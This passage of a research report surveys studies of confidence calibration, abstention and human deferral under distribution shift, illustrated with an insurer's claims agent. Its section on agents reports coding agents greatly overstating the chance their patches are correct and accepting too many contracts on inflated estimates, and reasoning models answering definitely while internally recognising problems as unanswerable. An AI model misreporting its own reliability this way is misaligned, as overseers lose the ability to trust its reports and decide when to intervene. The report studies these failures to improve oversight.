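Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of confidence methods under shift. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs, then tested them on similar photographs with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. One method was temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The designer chooses the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on familiar data. Another was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks.

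On CIFAR-10, the small photographs that Geifman and El-Yaniv also used, calibration error varied widely across the distorted versions:

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling worked well under mild distortion, but its error was 0.18 or more on a quarter of the distorted sets. On a data set of online advertisements, where the researchers simulated shift by replacing some category labels at random, scaling slightly raised the median error, from 0.097 to 0.113. A good calibration score on familiar data is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar data. Ensembles did best overall, and most of their benefit came from the first five networks. Making a single network larger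 didn't help.

Ovadia and colleagues also mixed genetic sequences from ten groups of bacteria that a classifier had been trained on with sequences from 60 groups that it hadn't. When confidence was 90% or higher, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time. At the insurer's costs, acting on those predictions would be more than three times as expensive as reviewing them all.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a language model to find answers in Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an equal mixture of similar questions and questions from one of five other collections, such as news articles or trivia. Its accuracy was about 81% on the familiar questions and between 18% and 48% on the unfamiliar ones. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions but only 45% on unfamiliar ones. Because it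 was underconfident on familiar questions and overconfident on unfamiliar ones, ranking the mixed questions by confidence was a less reliable way to tell which answers were more likely to be right.

The researchers also trained a separate predictor of whether the model would answer correctly, using the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained one version only on familiar questions and another on both these and questions from an unfamiliar collection that was not used in the test. They then measured how many questions each method could answer while keeping accuracy at 80% or 90%.

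| Confidence signal | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Predictor trained on familiar questions | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Predictor that also saw other unfamiliar questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, poor ranking made the system abstain on about 27 in every 100 questions that it could have answered with a perfect signal. The trained predictor recovered only 8 of these. It helped most when its extra examples resembled the test questions, and it had almost no advantage when all the questions came from one source.

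Some of the apparent overconfidence came from the scoring. In one pairing of collections, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 of their predictor's confident answers that had been marked wrong and found that 62% were acceptable but worded differently from the expected answers. On most of the collections, the model got 40% to 50% of the unfamiliar questions right, so deferring on all of them would throw away many good answers.

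### Questions that only look answerable

Confidence is even less likely to fall when a case looks routine but lacks something essential. Kamath and colleagues tried using low confidence to identify questions that the accompanying passage didn't answer. Their method scored 54%, against 49% for a baseline that treated every question alike.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets. In one example, a dog's owner states the prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but leaves out the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise. Still others concern events after the model's training, so the answer it learned is out of date, which is a case of concept shift. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model held back, asked for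 more information or pointed out the problem.

Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical ones. Making a model larger had almost no effect. On questions with out-of-date answers, models that were more accurate in general tended to be worse at abstaining. A second language model judged whether each response counted as abstention and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may not mean much.

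Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which learn to write out long working before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training cut abstention by 24% on average, including in mathematics and science, the subjects it was meant to improve. When the researchers deleted the background to a problem and left only the final question, the models often invented the missing facts. Allowing more working generally raised accuracy on answerable questions, but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer. The researchers suspect that training which rewards only correct final answers encourages models to commit to an answer.

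These models date mostly from 2024, but later work finds the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from several families with their ordinary versions and again found that the reasoning models had more trouble abstaining. Part of the problem may be that models don't express what they recognize. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet fail to abstain. If that knowledge doesn't affect the confidence a model states, a threshold on stated confidence can't make use of it. Kirichenko and colleagues did increase abstention with an instruction that described when to abstain, and it caused little needless abstention.

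### Agents that misjudge their own work

An agent on a long task has to predict whether a whole series of actions will succeed. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 software tasks that required changes averaging 107 lines across about four files. After an agent finished, the same underlying model inspected the result and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
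|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The confidence estimates are far too high, and their ability to rank good patches above bad ones is close to chance, although with only 100 tasks the AUROC figures are uncertain by about 0.12 either way. Rescaling GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates to match its results reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 but added no information about which patches were good. An agent using the rescaled estimates with a 90% threshold would have to hand over practically every task.

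Asking the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this lowered estimates equally for good and bad patches. For the other two models, estimates fell further on bad patches, which would make it easier to rank good patches above bad ones, but the sample was too small to be sure.

More information didn't reliably improve the estimates either. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates during the task, and Claude's average prediction fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. Its true success rate was 27%, so it went from overconfident to underconfident. Its confidence fell in 97% of runs, by similar amounts whether the run eventually succeeded or failed, so a fixed threshold would have triggered late requests for help largely regardless of whether the agent needed it.

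Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that confidence moved in the opposite direction. They asked the working agent for an estimate after every action on a different set of software tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. The two studies used different models, tasks and questions, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. Neither study provides evidence that an agent's estimate will naturally improve as it learns more about a task.

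Barkan and colleagues also tested whether bad estimates lead to bad decisions. They offered each model a series of nine coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure. The models had an even chance of being able to complete each one. Their choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities of success, but those probabilities were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. This suggests that giving an agent a better decision rule won't help much until its estimates improve.

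The reliability of a confidence estimate also depends on when it is taken. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed agents built on five open-weight models as they searched the web to answer difficult questions. Halfway through, average stated confidence was 77%, while the success rate was 31%. None of the signals they tracked, including output probabilities, had an AUROC above 0.60 at that point. After the last step, the AUROC of stated confidence reached 0.85.

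They attribute much of the difference to changes of plan. On one set of questions, the agent abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of runs, and the average run had more than eight abandoned lines. Confidence in an approach that the agent later drops is weak evidence about the final answer. An intervention threshold of 90%, applied halfway through each run, caught 96% of the runs that would fail, but only because it flagged roughly nine in ten of all runs. A person reviewing the flagged runs would have done only slightly better than someone reviewing runs picked at random.

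A good confidence signal at the end of a task may be enough for an agent that only reads web pages, because someone can reject the answer before it does harm. That signal comes too late for an agent that has already sent a payment. Li and colleagues found more useful early signals in command-line work, where actions leave lasting changes and agents switched plans less often. Midway through these tasks, AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models.

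Most of these results concern difficult tasks, which are not necessarily unfamiliar. *Blind Spots* (2026) comes closer to testing distribution shift because it compares the same models on two sets of command-line tasks, one harder than the other. All the models predicted lower success rates on the harder set, but their actual success rates fell by more. The gap between predicted and actual success grew from 13 points to 15 for GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, and from 38 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

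### Where newer models have improved

Progress in reducing overconfidence depends on the model family. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence on short coding tasks fell steadily across successive Claude models, and their ranking seemed to improve too, but they saw no such trend in OpenAI's GPT models or Meta's Llama models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that accuracy and calibration often diverged across model families. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a system that guesses at random and states its true odds of being right.

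Recent models can differ widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents on questions that required them to find evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Its stated confidence was above 90% on nearly all answers, so almost none would have gone to a reviewer under the insurer's threshold. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

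A model can also look well calibrated by luck. In a preliminary study for a benchmark of agents' time management, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked two coding agents to forecast how many minutes each task would take them. Both answered roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's runs averaged 85 minutes, so its average forecast of 99 was close, while GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes against a forecast of 72. On tasks that Opus 4.8 finished in under 25 minutes, its forecasts were about as far off as GPT-5.5's. These forecasts were of time, not success, but confidence that barely varies from task to task can likewise look accurate until the mix of tasks changes.

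Training aimed at confidence helps as well. Hathidara cut a small agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 by rewarding estimates that matched the final outcome. Most of the gain came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail, and the agent still had difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models' confidence on mathematics, which also improved their calibration on unfamiliar general-knowledge and science questions, though it remained imperfect there.

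## Detecting the shift and resetting the threshold

The insurer loses money on flood claims because it chose its threshold for ordinary ones. It could try to recognise unfamiliar claims, find a confidence score that ranks claims better after a shift, watch recent claims for signs of change, or adjust the threshold over time. Several of these methods work without correct answers from the new setting, but the insurer can't use those to measure how often its agent is now wrong.

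### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

The most direct repair is to detect unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection, and send them to a person. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the classifier's highest output probability to detect both unfamiliar inputs and ordinary mistakes, which it treated as related problems. That probability tended to be lower in both cases than for correct answers.

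Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that these detectors measure something other than whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Some measure how uncertain the classifier is between the categories it knows, so they flag familiar but ambiguous pictures. Others measure how far an input's features, the numbers a network computes just before its final decision, are from those of the training examples. But a network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only features that separate the two, so it may confidently classify an airplane as a cat.

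In one test, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. A distance-based detector separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. With networks trained on ImageNet, limiting the distance measure to the most useful features raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse, so a designer would have to know in advance which shift to expect. Larger models and ensembles didn't remove the problem.

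A perfect detector would still be a poor rule for deferral. Liang and colleagues point out that it would still accept familiar cases the model gets wrong. It would also send a person every unfamiliar case, including any the model would have got right. On the mixed day with 500 ordinary and 500 flood claims, if the agent deferred every flood claim and settled every ordinary one, the insurer would pay 500 for reviews and about 178 for errors. That is 678 in total, more than the 648 it pays with the old 90% threshold and no detector. The detector is more useful for choosing which threshold to apply, since using 90% for ordinary claims and 97% for flood claims cuts the cost to 498. But the insurer can't know that 97% suits flood claims until someone has checked some of them.

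### Ranking decisions after a shift

A second repair keeps the goal of rejecting likely errors but replaces the confidence score with one meant to rank errors below correct answers even on shifted data. Liang and colleagues use the margin, the gap between a network's two highest raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. Multiplying all the raw scores by the same positive constant doesn't change the network's answers or which of two cases has the larger margin, but it can change which has the higher top probability.

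The tests used ImageNet photographs, first alone and then mixed with distorted copies and with pictures of objects outside the network's thousand categories. The table gives the average selective risk over all coverage levels and over low ones, where the network answers only the cases it is most confident about.

| Confidence score | Familiar images, coverage up to 10% | Mixed images, coverage up to 10% | Familiar images, all levels | Mixed images, all levels |
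|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.4% | 5.4% |
| Highest output probability | 3.2% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| Distance to nearest familiar examples | 1.0% | 1.2% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| Energy, a score for detecting unfamiliar input | 8.1% | 14.1% | 6.9% | 11.8% |

The margin helps most among the decisions the system is surest about. When the researchers mixed familiar images only with images of unknown objects, using the highest output probability as the confidence score gave an average risk of 13.1% at coverage levels up to 10%, compared with 12.6% across all levels. A designer who raised the threshold on that score would have sent more cases to people without making the remaining answers safer.

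On product reviews and wildlife camera photographs, the margin did only about as well as the highest output probability. In a small simulation with very heavy noise, it was no longer better at high coverage. Liang and colleagues reply that a classifier in that state needs to be replaced before anyone considers when it should abstain. Their method improves how cases are ranked, but they leave open how to choose the threshold.

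Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the model is right and that it is wrong. The best score for an input x is the ratio

s(x) = p_c(x)/p_w(x),

where p_c(x) is how common inputs like x are among the cases the model gets right, and p_w(x) how common they are among those it gets wrong. Of all the rules that reject a given share of right answers, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. The odds that the model is right equal this ratio multiplied by the overall odds of a right answer, so ranking cases by the ratio is the same as ranking them by the true p in the cost rule.

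Nobody knows the two distributions exactly, so Heng and Soh estimate them from distances. Their score compares an input's distance from training examples the model got right with its distance from those it got wrong. An unfamiliar input can still pass if it lies much closer to the successes than to the failures. On ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, the average area under the risk–coverage curve fell from 9.8% with ordinary nearest-neighbour distance to 5.9% with their score. The margin alone gave 5.7%, and combining the two gave 5.0%.

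The method needs labelled examples, but not many. With about one labelled image per category, it performed as well as the margin alone, and it improved as the researchers added more. On shifted product reviews the gain was small, from 13.9% for the highest output probability to 13.6% for the best combination. Since the labelled examples come from the old setting, the method assumes that the model's new failures resemble its past ones. If the insurer starts to write off cars it used to repair, a claim may lie close to many past successes and still get the wrong settlement.

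### Alarms on recent cases

A run of strange claims is stronger evidence of a shift than a single one. The agent defers on 5% of ordinary claims, or an average of 2.5 in every 50. The insurer could raise an alarm at eight or more deferrals in 50 claims, which would happen by chance in about one in 300 windows of 50 ordinary claims. The agent would defer on about 20 of 50 flood claims, so the alarm would almost certainly go off.

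*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) develops this idea for image classifiers. The method uses familiar data to calculate a lower bound on coverage at each of ten thresholds, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv had bounded selective risk. It needs no labels because it counts accepted cases instead of errors. It then adds up how far the coverage of a recent window falls below each bound, and signals a shift if the total is large enough.

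Checking coverage at several thresholds can reveal a shift that a single threshold misses. When a network was given 1,000 photographs of unknown objects, its coverage stayed within the bound at the threshold meant for 90% coverage. It fell outside the bounds at stricter thresholds, most clearly near 40% coverage. The operator of an agent that rarely defers could therefore miss a shift by watching only the actual deferral rate.

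The detector also works better on larger windows. With ResNet50, a common network, its AUROC was 0.78 on windows of 10 images and 0.95 on windows of 50. When set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary windows, it missed 84% of shifted windows with 10 images and 17% of those with 50. An insurer that receives 1,000 claims a day would collect 50 in about an hour, but an agent that makes one large payment a week would need about a year.

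An alarm can go off even when the agent is as accurate as before. The new claim form would trigger one because it lowers every confidence figure by 10 points, although the agent's settlements are no worse. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, try to detect only shifts that may hurt accuracy. They train extra classifiers to agree with the original on its training data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new cases. Doing both is hard if the new cases resemble the old ones. If the extra classifiers can easily disagree with the original, the training data don't determine the right answers for the new cases.

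Their test often needs few cases. With false alarms held to 5%, it detected a change of hospital from 10 tissue images in 97% of trials, while the best earlier method detected it in 42%. On a new collection of small photographs that differed only subtly from CIFAR-10, it detected the shift in about 35% of trials with 10 images and 92% with 50. But each test requires the original training data and several rounds of training, which would take a lot of computation for an agent built on a large language model.

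Ginsberg and colleagues also state that, without correct answers, no alarm can identify any shift other than a change in the inputs. If the insurer's rules change but the claims look the same, the alarm does not go off.

### Prediction sets that grow

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers. The user chooses how often the set must contain the right answer, such as 90% of the time. Statisticians call this share coverage, but this report uses "inclusion rate" because coverage also means the share of decisions an agent takes itself.

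Suppose the claims agent chooses between repairing a car, writing it off and refusing the claim, and gives each option a probability. The insurer takes 999 checked claims and ranks them by the probability the agent gave to the correct decision, highest first. The 900th value becomes the cutoff, and the set for each new claim contains every option with a probability at or above it. If a new claim comes from the same distribution as the checked claims, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Its correct decision is therefore in the set 90% of the time, even if the agent's probabilities are badly calibrated.

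A system can use the size of the set to decide when to defer. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024), a robot acts if its set contains one action and asks for help otherwise, so the help rate is the share of sets that don't contain exactly one action. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), the robots first try choosing their actions in a different order, which sometimes narrows the set to one action, and ask the user only if this keeps failing.

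After a shift, recalculating the cutoff makes the sets larger. Suppose the cutoff is 30% on ordinary claims, and the agent gives a claim probabilities of 70% for repair, 25% for a write-off and 5% for refusal. The set contains only "repair", so the agent settles the claim. On flood claims, the agent more often gives the correct decision a low probability, so the cutoff may have to fall to 20% to keep the inclusion rate at 90%. A claim with the same probabilities then has both "repair" and "write-off" in its set and goes to the reviewer.

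If nobody recalculates the cutoff, the sets stay small and miss the right answer more often. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the increase in the miss rate by the total variation distance, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.2, sets that were supposed to include the right answer 90% of the time could include it only 70% of the time.

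The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds for deferral, because it limits misses as a share of all claims, not of the claims the agent handles alone. If the agent acts alone on only 30% of claims, the permitted misses, 10% of all claims, could all fall among them, for a selective risk of 33%. To guarantee that this risk stays within the agent's 10% break-even point while it still handles 30% of claims alone, the insurer would have to require an inclusion rate of 97%, which would probably enlarge the sets and raise the deferral rate again. The human–robot study also limits the help rate, but its method works only if some setting satisfies both limits.

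#### Reweighting for a known change in inputs

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to recalculate the cutoff without new labels if only the inputs have changed. The method weights each checked case by how common such inputs are now divided by how common they were before. If the new setting has more hard cases, the hard cases in the old sample count for more and the prediction sets grow.

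They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from sections of aircraft wing, with a target of 90%.

| Test data and method | Average inclusion rate |
|---|---|
| No shift, ordinary method | 90.2% |
| Shifted inputs, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Shifted inputs, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted inputs, estimated weights | 91.0% |

They trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and used its odds that an input was new as that input's weight. This requires many inputs from the new setting but not their correct answers.

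Reweighting makes the old sample less informative. Suppose 50 of the insurer's 1,000 checked claims involved water damage, and half of all new claims do. Each water claim then gets a weight of 10 and each other claim about 0.53. The usual estimate of effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is about 190. The cutoff is as uncertain as if the insurer had checked 190 claims instead of 1,000. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible samples, so an insurer with an unlucky sample may do worse. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) addresses this by setting a stricter inclusion rate than the user needs, which makes the sets larger.

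The method fails if the old sample contains nothing like the new cases. *KMM-CP* (2026) gives the usual condition, that any input possible in the new setting was also possible in the old one. If a very unusual claim's weight is accurate, the agent will at least defer. With a 90% target, this happens once the claim's weight exceeds a ninth of the combined weight of the checked claims, because its prediction set then contains every option. This safeguard doesn't cover a changed rule about write-offs, because the weights depend only on the inputs.

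Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, avoid the weights by measuring how uncertain the model is across a batch of new cases and enlarging all the sets if that uncertainty is high. This came close to the target inclusion rate on all but the most severe shifts they tried, but it has no formal guarantee and relies on the model becoming less certain when it becomes less accurate. If an agent stays 95% confident while its accuracy falls to 80%, the method would enlarge the sets little, if at all.

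#### Adjusting the cutoff from feedback

The online form of conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shift. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) update the permitted miss rate after every case:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, α_t is the rate used to build the current set, and γ is the step size. The value of err_t is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and the paper's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. A success raises it by 0.05 points, so nine successes cancel one miss.

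They prove that the long-run miss rate approaches the target whatever happens to the data. In their test on share prices, a fixed cutoff failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to 90%. With these settings, however, the guarantee ensures a miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after about 18,000 cases, or 18 days of claims.

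It can also hold while the agent is useless. If misses push α_t below zero, the set contains every possible answer and the agent has to defer. If an agent were wrong every time it acted alone, the method would still meet its 10% target by making the agent defer nine decisions in ten.

The next day's share price shows whether a forecast was right without anyone having to ask, but settling a claim usually doesn't show whether the decision was right. Later versions such as *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) aim to adapt faster, but they still use the right answer at every step. If the insurer updated the cutoff only on deferred claims, the result could be worse than not updating it. Those claims have larger sets, which rarely leave out the right answer, so the method would record mostly successes and shrink the sets.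 This would make the agent defer fewer claims during a shift, when it should defer more.

### Recalibrating on flood claims

Suppose the insurer has labels for a representative sample of flood claims. It keeps the threshold at 90% but replaces each confidence figure with the accuracy it measures in the sample, so 99% becomes 97%, 95% becomes 80% and 60% becomes 50%. The agent then defers 700 claims and makes 9 errors on the other 300, and the total cost falls from 1,090 to 790. Raising the threshold to 97% on the old figures would have the same effect.

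Correct calibration has raised the deferral rate from 40% to 70%. The saving over reviewing everything is only 21%, compared with almost 80% on ordinary claims. Better calibration can't restore the earlier saving, because the agent gets many of the 700 deferred claims wrong. The deferral rate may fall if the agent learns from the reviewer's answers, but some deferral is unavoidable on unfamiliar claims.

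The insurer needs correct answers from the new setting to learn when its agent should ask for them. The reviewer supplies some every day, but only for the claims the agent defers, which under the old confidence figures are the 400 at 60% confidence. The insurer can learn from those answers about the agent's accuracy at that level, which is 50%, but not about the 60 errors a day at 95%.

The insurer could try to extend the correction to the other levels by subtracting 10 points from every confidence figure. Or, because the odds of being right at the 60% level have fallen by a third, from 1.5 to 1, it could reduce the odds at every level by a third. The second method turns 95% into about 93%, which is still above the threshold.

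| Correction to the agent's confidence | Claims deferred | Errors nobody reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 69 | 1,090 |
| Subtract 10 points, based on deferred claims | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Reduce the odds by a third, based on deferred claims | 400 | 69 | 1,090 |
| Measure each level on a representative sample | 700 | 9 | 790 |

Both corrections fit the deferred claims perfectly, so the insurer can't choose between them using the labels it has, even though one makes the agent pointless and the other changes nothing. Complaints about settled claims would add some information, but customers who were paid too much seldom complain.

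The insurer can detect the shift by reviewing a random sample of the claims the agent would have settled alone. If it reviews 100 of the 600 flood claims before payment, about 50 will be at the 95% level, and it should find about 10 of those wrong. If the true error rate at that level were only 10%, it would find 10 or more errors only about one time in 40. The reviews cost 100 and prevent about 11.5 errors that would have cost 115, so they save more than they cost on the first day.

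The same check on ordinary claims would cost 100 and prevent errors worth only about 16. The net cost would add roughly 40% to the insurer's daily bill of 205, which is too much for a permanent routine. The insurer could instead check 10 settled claims a day, at a net cost of about 8, and switch to 100 when the deferral rate sets off an alarm. The daily sample is meant to catch changes that don't affect the agent's confidence and so wouldn't set off the alarm, but at 10 claims a day this may take a week or more.

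## The least an agent must defer in unfamiliar territory

Reweighting old claims can give the insurer a guarantee without new labels, but only if the old claims include cases like the new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues studied what can be guaranteed when the old claims include no such cases. Their framework, PQ learning, limits errors on new cases, however unfamiliar, and allows as much deferral as that limit requires.

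### What PQ learning promises

P is the distribution of cases in training and Q the distribution in use. The learner receives examples from P with their correct answers and examples from Q without them. It produces a classifier and a set of cases on which the classifier will answer, and it rejects all other cases. With enough examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, it must achieve

(share of P cases rejected) + (share of Q cases answered wrongly) ≤ ε

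for any P and Q, and for any ε and δ the user chooses.

As in conformal prediction, the errors here are a share of all new cases, not only of those the system answers.

With the threshold at 90%, the insurer's agent defers on 5% of ordinary claims and settles 6.9% of flood claims wrongly, for a total of 11.9%. At 97%, it defers on 20% of ordinary claims and settles 0.9% of flood claims wrongly, for a total of 20.9%. No threshold on the agent's confidence gets the total below 11.9%, whereas a PQ learner with enough data could bring it as low as the insurer wanted.

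Although the insurer is worried about flood claims, the limit applies to rejections of ordinary claims because no method can guarantee few rejections on cases that may have nothing in common with its training data. Limiting rejections on P prevents a system from avoiding errors by rejecting everything, and it also indirectly limits rejections on Q.

### How far the deferral rate can rise

The indirect limit uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. For any fixed rejection rule,

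rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + total variation distance.

The proof uses the fact that you can produce a random case from Q by drawing one from P and then, with probability equal to the distance between P and Q, replacing it. The rule can reject the final case only if it would have rejected the original or if you replaced the original, so the chance of rejection under Q is at most the sum of those two probabilities.

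| Stated confidence | Share of ordinary claims | Share of flood claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 30% | −50 points |
| 95% | 15% | 30% | +15 points |
| 60% | 5% | 40% | +35 points |

The absolute differences add up to 100 points, so the distance is 0.5. Turning 100 ordinary claims into the flood mix means replacing 50 of the 80 claims at 99% confidence with 15 at 95% and 35 at 60%. A rule that rejects the two lower-confidence groups rejects 20% of ordinary claims, so it can reject at most 70% of flood claims. It rejects exactly 70%, because all 50 replacements fall in those two groups. With the threshold at 90%, the limit is 55% and the actual rate is 40%.

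This calculation works because the rule uses only stated confidence. A rule that also used the photographs could separate the two kinds of claim completely, since ordinary claims show no silt or waterlines. The distance between the full claim files would then be 1, and the bound would allow the agent to defer every flood claim. The ceiling on deferrals is lower for the confidence rule, but it guarantees nothing about that rule's errors.

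The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a system that decides whether mushrooms are edible, trained on 100 equally common species. In use, its cases come from ten equally common species, nine from training and one new. The distance is 0.91, mostly because the nine familiar species are ten times as common as before. But the system only has to reject the new species, which makes up 10% of cases. They prove a second bound that accounts for this. If no case in a group is more than Λ times as common as before, rejections from that group, as a share of all cases in use, are at most Λ times the rejection rate on P. A system that rejects nothing in training therefore accepts all nine familiar species, however common they become.

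### Finding rules that fit the old data but disagree on the new

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier on the old cases, then searches for a second classifier that gives the same answers on all of them but different answers on many new ones. Since either could equally well be true, it rejects every new case on which the two disagree, then repeats the search among the cases that remain. It stops when no such second classifier disagrees with the first on more than a share ε of the new cases.

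They illustrate the problem with intervals on a line. Suppose the insurer repairs a car if the damage lies between two amounts that the agent doesn't know. Below the lower amount the customer pays, and above the upper one the insurer writes the car off. In the old claims, the insurer repaired cars with damage from £600 to £4,000, but none with damage of £300 or less or £7,000 or more. There were no claims between £300 and £600, or between £4,000 and £7,000.

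The agent's classifier might label claims from £600 to £4,000 as "repair". Another rule, which uses that label from £301 to £6,999, gives the same result on every old claim. If 300 of the 1,000 new claims lie between £4,000 and £7,000, and another 8 between £300 and £600, the two rules label 308 claims differently. Rejectron rejects the claims in both ranges. Every interval that fits the old claims then matches the classifier on all the remaining new claims, so the search ends with a deferral rate of 30.8%.

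The algorithm limits errors because the true rule is itself a possible rival. It fits all the old claims, so if it disagreed with the classifier on more than a share ε of the accepted new claims, the search would have found a rival and continued. The search takes at most 1/ε rounds because each round removes more than a share ε of the new claims. Rejectron never rejects a claim from the training sample, because every rival agrees with the classifier there, so it will rarely reject future ordinary claims if the rules are simple and the sample is large.

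What an agent must defer depends on how much the plausible rules disagree about the new cases, so it doesn't need to defer a case merely because it is new. If every old claim had been for a whole number of pounds and every new one included some pence, the total variation distance would be 1. But a claim for £2,000.50 would still lie between known repairs, so every interval that fits the old claims would give the same answer for it. The agent defers less if it considers a narrower set of rules, but the guarantee fails if the true rule lies outside that set. It also fails if the insurer changes its write-off limit, since the old claims then no longer show the true rule.

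### Why the new cases are needed

Suppose none of the old claims led to a repair. The classifier then never predicts "repair", but the true interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring old claims. A system that hadn't seen the new claims would have to reject every gap to be safe, which would mean rejecting almost every future ordinary claim. Once it has the new claims, it can count how many fall in each gap. A gap that contains 3 of them can cause at most 3 errors, so the system can accept the risk there and reject only the gaps where many new claims cluster.

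A system that sets its rejection rule without seeing the new cases is also vulnerable to anyone who finds one of its mistakes and repeats it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on SelectiveNet, a classifier of this kind that Geifman and El-Yaniv designed to abstain. They took one misread image of each of eight handwritten lower-case letters, made 3,000 almost identical copies, and mixed these with ordinary images. SelectiveNet rejected 21% of the ordinary letters and only 24% of the mixture, and it misread the copies it accepted. When the unfamiliar images were capital letters instead, it rejected 46% of the mixture and made few errors on the rest.

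The researchers trained a program to tell old images from new ones and rejected the images it confidently identified as new. This simple method worked on both mixtures, catching most of the copies and capitals while rejecting few ordinary letters.

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows with four points that this shortcut can fail. Suppose the possible rules are straight lines through the centre of a compass, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The old cases lie at north and south, and the new ones also include east and west. Knowing the answers at north and south doesn't settle those at east and west, so the system should reject the last two. But no line through the centre has north and south on one side and east and west on the other, so a program limited to such lines can't separate the old cases from the new ones.

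Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, avoids this problem by first dividing the cases according to the classifier's answer. If the classifier labels north and east "yes", a line can separate those two. The algorithm then searches each half for new cases in a way that avoids rejecting old ones. It also needs a less powerful training procedure than Rejectron, which requires one that finds the best-fitting rule even when many labels are wrong. For many kinds of rule, no fast procedure of that sort is known.

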